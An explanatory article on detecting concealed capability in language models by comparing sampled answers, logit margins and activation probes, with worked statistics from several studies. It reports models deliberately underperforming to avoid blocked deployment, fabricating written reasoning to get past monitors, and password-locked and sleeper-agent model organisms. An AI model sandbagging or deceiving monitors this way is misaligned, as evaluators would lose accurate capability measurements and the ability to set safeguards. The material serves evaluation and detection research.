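# Comparing a model's answers, logits and internal probes to detect concealed capability

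## Three ways to read a model's answer, and why evaluators compare them

An evaluator can test whether a language model is more capable than its answers show by comparing the text it produces, the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, and the internal activations that produced those probabilities. If the text is wrong but the internals point to the right answer, the model's test score may understate its ability. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. But the readings can also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as a bias towards one answer word, and much of the research is about how to tell these from the worrying ones.

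### One question, followed through a model

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) asked several open models what colour corn is. The prompt states that corn is yellow, poses the question, lists four choices (A. yellow, B. grey, C. blue, D. pink) and ends where the answer should come. The model has to supply a letter.

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the larger models of that study. A layer does not replace the vectors. It computes something from them and adds the result. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, the vector after layer ℓ is

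h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where the attention term moves information between positions in the text, the MLP term transforms the vector at each position separately, and h′_ℓ is the vector once attention has made its contribution. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. For the corn question the important ones sit at the last position of the prompt, because the model predicts the next token from there.

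After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). This completes the forward pass. The decoding procedure then chooses a token, either by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The chosen token, such as the letter A, appears on the screen.

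A model's choice of letter takes shape well before the final layer. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran two versions of a question, with the right answer under different letters, and copied the last-position activations from one run into the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the output of layer 24 was enough to switch the predicted letter; later layers mostly raised that letter's probability. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to an earlier layer as if the network ended there. On 100 four-choice commonsense questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters went from 26% correct just before layer 25, about chance, to 87% just after it, and finished at 86%. Llama 3.1 8B changed more gradually, with 63% after its main jump and 80% at the output. Chance-level accuracy in the early layers does not prove that the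 answer is absent there because, as Barez and colleagues point out, early activations may have a different format from the final-layer activations that the output matrix normally receives.

### Three readouts and the access they need

Each way of extracting a model's answer is called a readout. Sampled text is the easiest to get, since anyone who can chat with a model can collect it. Token logits require a copy of the model or a provider that discloses log-probabilities. Log-probabilities work as well as logits for comparing two answers, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. The third readout is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. In practice, getting those activations requires having the weights or the cooperation of a developer who has them.

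For a question with two possible answers, the logits reduce to a single number, the margin, which is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. If the decoder must pick the likelier of those two tokens, a positive margin produces YES and a negative one NO. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, use this to show why the readouts can be ranked. The final activations determine the margin, and the margin determines the answer. Each step can lose information about which answer is correct but cannot add any. So the best possible predictor working from the final activations will do at least as well as the best one working from the margin, which will do at least as well as the best one working from the answer alone.

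We should therefore expect some readout gap in any model, whether or not it has a concealed capability. A readout gap is a difference in how well two readouts of the same model identify the correct answers to the same questions.

### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe gives each number in an activation vector a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the sum into a prediction. Training a probe changes only the probe's weights and leaves the language model unchanged. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They paired the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with true and false answers to get 5,918 labelled pairs. They ran each pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded the activations at the last token. Then they fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a subunit of the attention step, using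 four fifths of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. Many of the probes did no better than chance, which was 50%, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

How the data are split matters a good deal. A random split of pairs can put one answer to a question in the training set and another in the test set, so a probe may score higher because it was trained on the same question. Villuri and colleagues used a harder test. Their models judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises, in arguments built on 30 logical structures, each used in 20 subject areas. They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each structure. They also chose which layer to probe using only the training structures.

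Accuracy is an awkward way to compare readouts because it depends on where the cutoff between YES and NO falls. Researchers therefore often use the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Suppose a model judges six statements, with margins of 5, 4 and 2 for the three true ones and 3, 1 and 0.5 for the three false ones. All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and its accuracy is 50%. But the true statement has the higher margin in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Moving the cutoff from 0 to 1.5 would correct two of the three mistakes.

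Something very close to this happened in the logic experiment. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered YES to all 1,200 questions, half of which had NO as the right answer, so its text gave no information about which answer was correct. The log-probability margin had an AUC of 0.887, and the probe had an AUC of 0.964. Log-probabilities alone therefore recovered most of the information missing from the text, and probing the network's internals raised the AUC by about 0.08.

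A successful probe shows that the answer can be decoded from the model's activations, but Barez and colleagues note that later layers may never use what the probe finds.

### Why a low score may not reassure

AI companies and governments test models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as developing weapons or attacking computer systems, and use the results to decide on safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) warns that if a model conceals what it can do, a developer may release it with fewer protections than it needs. A high score is hard to get without the ability, but a model may get a low score either because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability and did not use it.

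*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because the right prompt may be hard to find. Elicitation means finding that prompt, or getting the same result by training the model or editing its activations.

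Sandbagging is strategic underperformance. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) use "strategic" to mean that the underperformance is deliberate and initiated by either the developer or the AI system. A developer might want to avoid regulation, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite the example of Volkswagen, which hid its cars' emissions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which a model itself underperformed. Researchers gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and its written reasoning stated the need to underperform. Tice and colleagues got a similar result from Mistral Large on school mathematics, in a test where the instructions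 asked for maximum performance and the warning appeared only in a developer's note among the files.

*Propensities Please* (2026) observes that sandbagging is underperformance relative to a capability that the evaluator may not know, so the evaluator may lack the baseline needed to detect it. Researchers therefore build model organisms, models to which they deliberately give a behaviour, so that they can test detection methods on cases where they already know the truth. For sandbagging, they usually use a password-locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model on prompts with a password, paired with strong answers, and prompts without it, paired with the answers of a much weaker model. In the coding version, they trained a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the poor programs of one with 1 billion unless the password was present. Supplying the password then reveals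 the model's true level. According to the Redwood Research post *Password-locked models*, one purpose is to see how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying".

That is a fair stand-in for a developer who hides a capability on purpose, but a weaker one for a model that works out for itself that a low score would be useful. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model which learned to underperform directly from examples may have no robust internal concept of sandbagging, and that its hidden ability may be easier to bring out than that of a model with its own reasons to underperform.

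### Answer probes and intent probes

This warning applies much more to one kind of probe than another. An answer probe is trained to identify the correct answer, while an intent probe is trained to detect whether the model is being deceptive or underperforming on purpose. Suppose a model that can read well says that the corn is blue. An answer probe might return "yellow" without showing why the model said "blue". An intent probe might flag the answer as deliberately wrong without identifying the correct colour.

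Barez and colleagues describe an intent probe that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team took the model's average activations for an exchange in which the assistant says it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for one in which it denies this. The difference gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is the position of its activations along that direction. The score separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUC above 0.99, although the training examples had nothing to do with the trigger.

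Much of the sandbagging literature uses probes of this kind. In its review of earlier work, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) groups activation probes with methods for detecting deception, and adds that they vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) lists a related probe for whether a model registers that it is under evaluation. Taylor and colleagues also relied on deception probes in the main phase of their auditing game.

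Evaluators need answer probes to compare readouts, because text, logits and probe results can disagree only if they all concern the same question. How well intent probes have performed is therefore little evidence about whether a withheld answer can be recovered.

### What a model can withhold

A sandbagging model might print B for a multiple-choice question about a dangerous virus when the correct choice is C. By withholding correct answers across a whole test, it hides the skill that the test was meant to measure.

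When a model refuses, it outputs a sentence declining to choose an answer. The evaluator can see that the answer is missing, but can't tell whether the model could have answered correctly.

Knowledge can also be suppressed by unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose a body of facts. Afterwards the model answers B for everyone, in tests and outside them. If the training worked, the model no longer has the facts. But Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of evidence that many unlearning techniques only hide capabilities, which jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) can often still bring out. In that case the model withholds a fact it still has, though nobody need be acting strategically.

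In deceptive underperformance, the model prints B and also gives plausible reasoning that leads to B, which hides the fact that it is withholding the answer. This can fool an evaluator who relies on reading the model's reasoning. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* cites experiments in which frontier models fabricated their written reasoning and got past monitors of it 16–36% of the time.

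Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model only against explicit refusals may teach it to underperform quietly instead.

### Where the idea comes from

The comparison grew out of a broader question that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raised in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train an AI system to report what it internally represents. They imagined a system that predicts what a vault's camera will show. Some plans produce a reassuring picture because a thief has tampered with the camera, and to predict that picture the system must in some sense represent the tampering. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried reading the activations directly. They fitted a probe without any correct answers, requiring only that it give a statement and its negation confident probabilities adding up to one. It averaged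 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When misleading examples in the prompt cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the probe's accuracy held steady. Li and colleagues then reported a 40% difference between probe accuracy and the accuracy of generated answers on TruthfulQA, though judging a supplied answer is easier than writing one. Such results encouraged talk of models that "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that interpretation on two models and three sets of questions. Their probes did beat the models' answers, but largely because the probes were better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of the three sets, and on the third they came with many probe errors.

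## What a gap between readouts can and cannot show

Even a model that hides nothing is likely to show some gap between readouts, so the size of a gap and the step at which it appears matter more than whether one exists.

### How information drops out on the way to the answer

For a YES-or-NO question, subtracting the NO row of the output matrix from the YES row gives a vector u. The margin is the product of u with the final activations:

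m = u · h_L.

Even a small model's final vector has around a thousand numbers, and taking its dot product with u reduces them to one, the margin. Two vectors that differ only in directions perpendicular to u have the same margin, so the margin can't distinguish them. Decoding then removes most of the remaining information, since margins of 0.1 and 9 both produce YES.

No rule applied to the margin can beat the best rule applied to the final activations, because anyone who has the activations can compute the margin, apply the same rule, and perhaps do better by using the other directions. Villuri and colleagues derive their ranking of the readouts from a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953. The ranking holds for every proper loss, meaning every scoring rule that gives the best expected score for reporting one's true probabilities.

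The answer is as informative as it can be only if u lines up with the direction that separates the true cases from the false ones and zero falls between the two groups. Training may approximately satisfy both conditions, but nothing guarantees it. The argument also doesn't establish the size of the gap, which may be too small to measure in a given model.

The same argument also applies to the prompt, so it cannot by itself show that a model has a concealed capability. The prompt determines all of the model's activations, so an ideal predictor that saw only the prompt would do at least as well as one that saw the activations. In the logic experiment described earlier, the premises and the conclusion settle the answer, so an unlimited reasoner could work it out from the text without any language model.

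What evaluators want to know is whether a simple reader can get at the answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as the linear ones, and define the usable information that X carries about Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the true value of Y. If the family contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two quantities is Shannon's mutual information, which processing X can never increase. With a limited family, processing X can increase the difference. For example, an ordinary reader cannot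 use an encrypted message until somebody decrypts it, but a reader with unlimited computing power could work out the contents without that help. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

A network's layers can do the same for the answer to a question. In Qwen3-0.6B, linear probes did little better than chance on the first few layers but reached an AUC of about 0.95 by layer 16. Villuri and colleagues therefore define what a model knows at a layer as how well a linear observer can predict the correct answer from that layer's activations, and what it expresses as how well the model's own answer predicts the correct one.

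Whether a model counts as knowing something in this sense depends on the method used to read its activations. A linear probe on the final activations could copy u, so it should do at least as well as the margin with enough training data, though it may do worse with too little. A probe on an earlier layer may do worse even with enough data. If the probe were itself a large network, it might solve the logic problem unaided, and the evaluator would wrongly credit the language model with the solution.

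### When free text departs from the margin

The ranking of readouts assumes that the model must answer YES or NO. In ordinary use it can write anything, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave neither answer on 113 of the 1,200 logic questions. The margin between YES and NO can still be computed for those questions, even though the model was not choosing between them.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, show how badly scoring only a fixed set of replies can mislead. They gave models a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on that passage, then asked how many of 100 readers with only the note would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B started by answering the multiple-choice question instead. It gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, and the five permitted numbers a combined probability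 of about five in a trillion. Software that scores only the permitted replies rescales their probabilities to add up to one, however small they are, and reports a forecast. Averaged over three Qwen models, these forecasts had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62.

A simple check is the option mass, the total probability the model gives to the first tokens of the permitted replies. Guo and colleagues treat a median below one half as a warning sign, but a low option mass does not always make the logits uninformative. In another of their tests, on whether models could judge their own answers, the words True and False had tiny probabilities, yet comparing the two still gave AUCs of 0.66 and 0.86 on two sets of questions.

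Sensitive topics make the problem worse. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the text answers of instruction-tuned models, and it singles out settings where the model is likely to refuse. Models often refuse questions about dangerous abilities.

Text can also do better than the margin when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because each new token becomes input to another forward pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the number of layers otherwise limits how many computations a transformer can do one after another, and that T intermediate tokens raise this limit to T. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results for idealised models. Transformers that answer at once, with numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with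 input length, can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. If the number of reasoning tokens can grow polynomially with input length, one type of idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which most theorists believe is a much larger class.

These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do, and a trained model may do much less. But the logic experiment suggests the same conclusion. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for its immediate margin with a fitted threshold.

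An answer given after reasoning and a logit margin measured before the reasoning come from different computations. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision--Language Models* (2026) includes a condition where this difference is easy to miss. It adds "Let me think step by step" to the prompt and then scores the answer options at the next token, where a model following the instruction would start to reason. An evaluator who compares readouts should take them from the same prompt and the same point in the reply.

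### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

A model's forced answers may carry no information about which answer is correct, as when it answers YES to every question. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for this by measuring the AUCs of the margin and of a probe.

| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Predicted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Move the threshold, with one fitted number or a prompt that recentres the margins |
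| Concealment | About 0.5 | High | Use the activations; moving the threshold will not help |
| Absence | Low | Low | None |

Under miscalibration, the cases where YES is right still tend to have higher margins than the others, but all the margins lie on one side of zero. An evaluator can fit a constant τ on questions with known answers and then use the sign of m − τ to choose between YES and NO. If YES is right half the time, the evaluator can subtract the median margin instead, which doesn't require known answers. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt may also centre the margins around zero, in which case the model's written answers improve.

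Under concealment, the margins of the two groups overlap completely, so no threshold separates them, although some other direction in the activations does. Villuri and colleagues use "concealment" to mean that the output direction misses the answer, not that the model is trying to hide anything. Conversely, a model could sandbag by miscalibration. If someone told it to say YES regardless of the case, its margins might all move above zero and still rank the cases correctly. Researchers can therefore use the regimes to identify where the answer is lost, but not to determine the cause.

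Absence means that linear probes recover no more information about the answer than the logit margin does, at any layer. This does not show that the model lacks the ability. A non-linear probe might find something, and a model that can't follow a long route without writing out its steps may be able to do so when it writes them. A sandbagging model that skipped the calculation would also fall under absence, because its activations would contain no answer.

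Real models mix the regimes. Miscalibration explained most of the gap in Qwen3-0.6B, and the probe recovered the small remainder. The scheme also doesn't cover cases where the margin's AUC is far below 0.5. The AUC fell to 0.03 in one test where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO and apparently swapped their meanings. Shifting the threshold can't fix this, but reversing every answer would. A model that deliberately chose wrong answers could produce the same pattern.

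### A definition of hidden knowledge

The regimes apply to a choice between two words. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a definition for factual questions with many possible answers. They take every pair made up of one correct answer a and one plausible wrong answer ã, and check whether a scoring method S gives the correct one the higher score. The model's knowledge of the question q, relative to that method, is the fraction of pairs in the right order:

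K_q(S) = (pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (all pairs).

Averaging over different wordings of the question gives K for the fact. An external scoring method may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

average K(internal) > highest average K(any external method) + Δ,

where Δ is an allowance that stops chance differences from counting. In their study, Gekhman and colleagues set it with a significance test.

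In a real example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Of the six candidate answers, Volvo and Volvo Buses were correct, and BMW, BMW Group, BMW engines and Stellantis were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put BMW first, at 0.761, and ordered three of the eight pairs correctly. Adjusting for answer length reduced that to two pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and ranking by the probability of a positive verdict, ordered five correctly. A probe on the activations ordered all eight correctly.

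The gap for this question is therefore 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. Comparing the probe only with the probability of generating each answer would have given a gap of 0.625. Nobody can try every external method (Gekhman and colleagues tried three), and leaving out a good one makes the hidden knowledge look larger than it is. On this definition, a miscalibrated model may have little or no hidden knowledge even if its text is useless, because its margin counts as an external score.

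K resembles the AUC but compares only answers to the same question. Suppose a probe scores the right and wrong answers to one question 0.9 and 0.8, and those to another 0.3 and 0.2. K is 1 for both questions, but pooling all four answers gives an AUC of 0.75, because the right answer to the second question scores below the wrong answer to the first. Pooling can also inflate a probe's score. A probe that detected only whether a question was familiar to the model might separate right answers from wrong ones across a whole dataset but be unable to choose between two answers to the same question. To reduce that risk, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one that the model produced when sampled more randomly.

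### Why the readouts need a common scale

In the Volvo example, the probe gave the two correct answers, Volvo Buses and Volvo, probabilities of 0.465 and 0.080. A cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected both, along with the four wrong answers. The probe's perfect K reflects only how it ranked the answers, whereas a model's printed answers also depend on the threshold, so the two aren't directly comparable.

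An idealised calculation shows how much this can matter. Let YES be correct for half the questions. Suppose the margins for those questions follow a normal distribution, and the margins for the others follow a second one with the same standard deviation. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is called d′. Villuri and colleagues measured a d′ of 1.72 for the margins of Qwen3-0.6B. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, then

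AUC = Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.216) ≈ 0.888,

best accuracy = Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.86) ≈ 80.5%.

*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives the formula for the AUC, which includes a square root because the difference between two independent draws varies more than either draw alone. The formula for accuracy follows from a relation in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020). The best threshold is halfway between the means, 0.86 standard deviations from each.

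If both distributions move upwards while the threshold stays at zero, accuracy falls. It is 71% when the halfway point between them is one standard deviation above zero, 56% at two and 51% at three. The AUC stays at 0.888 because adding the same amount to every margin leaves their order unchanged. For Qwen3-0.6B, the threshold offset was 4.6 standard deviations of the whole distribution of margins. With that offset in the idealised version, only about one NO case in ten million would have a negative margin, so the model would answer YES every time and score 50%, as the real one did. The measured AUC of 0.887 and the 81.0% accuracy with a fitted threshold are also very close to the calculated values.

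Along the best direction for a probe, d′ was 2.28, which by the same formulas gives an AUC of 0.947 and a best accuracy of 87.3%. The probe's measured AUC was 0.964, so the normal curves fit it less well. An evaluator who compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's text would report a gap of 37 percentage points. With the best threshold for each readout, the gap is about 7 points.

### From a gap to a strategy

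A gap that remains after this correction supports the claim that the activations contain usable information about the answer, provided that the gap also appears on new questions and the probe did not get the answers from somewhere else, such as its own training data. Showing that the model is sandbagging would take much more evidence.

A model can hold usable information without having the corresponding capability. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability only if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A miscalibrated model meets that standard if a few worked examples correct its answers, but a model with a concealed answer might not, because there may be no prompt that gets the model to use the information in its output. Recognising an answer can also be much easier than producing it. Gekhman and colleagues found questions on which a probe ranked the correct answer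 above every wrong one, although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. This difference may be even greater for dangerous abilities, because picking the right step of a laboratory procedure from four options is only a small part of being able to write the procedure.

A model can fail to use a capability without withholding anything. For example, a model that says YES to every question in every setting probably has a fault. A model is withholding an answer only if it could have given that answer at the time and something about the situation led it to give another. Researchers can test for this by changing a detail that should not affect ability, such as a warning about the consequences of a high score, and checking whether the correct answers return.

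*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for catching sabotage, faces a similar problem. It defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes is false, given the conversation so far, and acknowledges that a model's beliefs are hard to establish in general. Sometimes the conversation provides evidence of the belief, such as when a tool has just returned the true result and the model reports something else. An ordinary virology exam question provides no such evidence, because the answer is not in the prompt. If the evaluator then relies on the probe to show what the model believed, the evaluator is treating the probe's result as the belief itself, when it was only supposed to be evidence of that belief.

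To show that a model withheld an answer strategically, an evaluator also has to show why it did so. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) separates strategic deception from plain error and from stating known falsehoods without intending to deceive. Telling these apart requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. The paper argues that such claims are difficult to establish for current models at best, and that there may be no determinate answer. For example, one model might have learned by rote to print wrong answers when a password was missing, while another worked out that a low score would spare it from retraining. Both could print B while a probe recovered C, the correct answer. *Telling FIBS* looks only for knowing falsehoods, not deceptive intent, which seems a sensible limit for a probe.

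### How far a gap should move an evaluator

These alternative explanations matter more the more common they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator tests 1,000 models, of which 20 (2%) are concealing a capability. The test finds a gap in 90% of the concealing models and 40% of the honest ones, or 18 and 392 models respectively. A gap therefore roughly doubles the probability that a model is concealing a capability, from 2% to about 4% (18 of 410), but it is still very probably a false alarm.

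If only 5% of honest models show a gap, there are 49 false alarms instead of 392, and the probability rises to 18 in 67, or about 27%. The rate among honest models would have to fall below 2% to reach even odds. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase the probability far less, because it could add only two true positives.

The probability of concealment after a gap also depends on the starting figure. If the evaluator had good reason to think that 20% of such models conceal something, perhaps because their developer would profit from a low score, a gap would raise the probability to 36% with the less specific test and 82% with the more specific one. Repeating the test on further sets of questions adds less evidence than independent tests would, because a model with a strong bias towards YES will show a gap on all of them.

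Nobody knows the true rates for any current model, but harmless behaviour does trigger related tests. When Taylor and colleagues tried methods meant to bring out hidden ability, benign models sometimes improved too, especially at tic-tac-toe. In their auditing game, the team that built the models also caused false positives in deception probes by giving two models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives and repeating the answer options.

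How often honest models show a gap also depends on what the evaluator counts as one. If any difference counts, nearly every model will show a gap, and finding one will be almost no evidence of concealment. Comparing the probe with a recalibrated margin, instead of with the model's text, removes the cases that a shifted threshold explains. This would also remove a model that sandbagged by shifting its threshold, so the evaluator still has to ask why the threshold was off.

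## Gaps in models that hide nothing

To interpret a readout gap, an evaluator needs to know how large gaps get in models with no reason to underperform. Researchers have measured these gaps in logic, factual recall, exam questions, common misconceptions and arithmetic, nearly always in models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Probes outperform the models' written answers by anywhere from zero to about 40 percentage points, and the largest gaps tend to have mundane causes.

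### A model that always says YES

In their logic experiment, Villuri and colleagues used only questions with an exact right answer that the model can give in one word. They took 600 arguments with valid conclusions and paired each conclusion with a false one that differed by a single edit. Usually the edit made a positive statement negative, or the reverse. In 27 cases it swapped two parts of the sentence, leaving nearly the same words in a different order.

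Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, although the probe had an AUC of 0.964. It also answered YES to another 503 false conclusions that a program had written by fixed rules, and still answered YES when the prompt reversed the order of the two options. Negating the question reversed every correct answer, and accuracy fell to 38%. The model gave few NO answers, mostly to false conclusions, for which the correct answer was now YES.

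The probe detected more than wording. A score based on the words that a conclusion shared with its premises had an AUC of 0.759, and the probe still reached 0.897 on 73 false conclusions built from the same words as the true ones. But some of its success came from how plausible a conclusion sounded by itself. With the premises deleted from the prompt, a probe on the same model's activations had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises included. Plausibility helped much less when the false conclusion swapped who did what to whom. In those cases, deleting the premises cut the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592. So the model did compute something about validity, though the headline figure of 0.964 overstates how much.

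### Repairing the answers with one number

Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0% by fitting a threshold, which was about 2.93 whichever logical structure they left out of the fitting. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well.

Other ways of recalibrating did much worse. One established method estimates a model's bias by replacing the content with a meaningless placeholder. Here the estimate moved by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder, and accuracy reached only 55.9%. Reusing a threshold from a different wording of the prompt gave 77–83% accuracy when the two wordings had similar offsets, but 63–75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. An evaluator should therefore fit the threshold on the exact prompt used in the test.

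Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as fitting a threshold. On 1,120 questions from structures that the examples did not cover, the threshold offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and the model's written answers were 81.4% accurate. The margin's AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples reordered some questions, since the margins before and after had a rank correlation of 0.79, but mostly they shifted the whole distribution to the correct position.

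To see whether this was specific to one small model, the team tested five models from three families with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two option orders, for 120 combinations in total. In the 90 where the labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond an offset of about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however well the margin ranked the conclusions. The margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. If one of these models scored badly after a change of wording, the most likely reason was that its threshold had moved.

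Qwen3-0.6B was biased towards YES before any training to be agreeable. Its base version had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES almost every time. The base version of the 4-billion-parameter model had an offset of −0.2 and was 91.4% accurate.

### What remains in larger models

The threshold problem had gone by 4 billion parameters, and the probe's advantage over the margin had nearly gone too.

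| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUC (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8-billion-parameter model scored lower on its written answers than the model half its size because 113 of its replies contained no YES or NO. Of the replies that did, 93.7% were right. An evaluator who marked those 113 replies wrong and compared the model's written accuracy with a probe's would find a gap of about ten points, nearly all of it due to formatting.

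A small advantage for the probe remained at both larger sizes, with 95% confidence intervals that just exclude zero. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 questions wrong, and the probe answered 52 of them (63.4%) correctly. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, only 1.8 points above the model's, so it must also have missed about 30 questions that the model got right. Looking only at a model's mistakes exaggerates the probe's advantage, and so the amount of hidden knowledge, because it leaves out the questions that only the model got right.

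### Answers that come out reversed

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters. For example, one instruction was to answer B if the premises supported the conclusion and A if they did not. With these combinations, the larger models' rankings were reversed, which produced the AUC of 0.03 mentioned earlier, and fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, offers a possible explanation for this. It describes a two-stage computation in which the model selects the content of an answer and then binds that content to a symbol. If only the second stage fails, the model can select the right answer but consistently print the wrong letter. Nobody had given these models a reason to avoid the right answers.

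### The maze test

A false sentence can sound false, so Villuri and colleagues built a second task where that is impossible. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes several moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model has to say whether the ant ends at a given pair of coordinates. For the false cases, the researchers shuffled the true endpoints among routes with the same number of steps, so that true and false coordinates had identical distributions. A probe given only the coordinates scored an AUC of 0.500.

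Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six steps, the AUC was 0.538 for its margin and 0.581 for the probe. The small model apparently could not follow routes of that length without writing anything down, so the comparison was correct in finding little to recover. This is reassuring about the method, because a probe with hundreds of inputs and 1,600 examples could have found a pattern in noise.

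On routes of two or three steps, which the model could partly follow, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. By the normal-curve formulas given earlier, those values correspond to best accuracies of about 56% and 65%. The gap of 0.12 is the largest between a probe and a margin in these experiments, and it appeared where the model was weak at the task. A half-learned skill can therefore produce a margin close to chance and a moderately successful probe, the same pattern an evaluator might expect from a model hiding a modest ability.

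A model with 1.7 billion parameters showed the more familiar pattern on the maze task. It was 52.5% accurate, but its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9%.

### Facts a model can recognise but not produce

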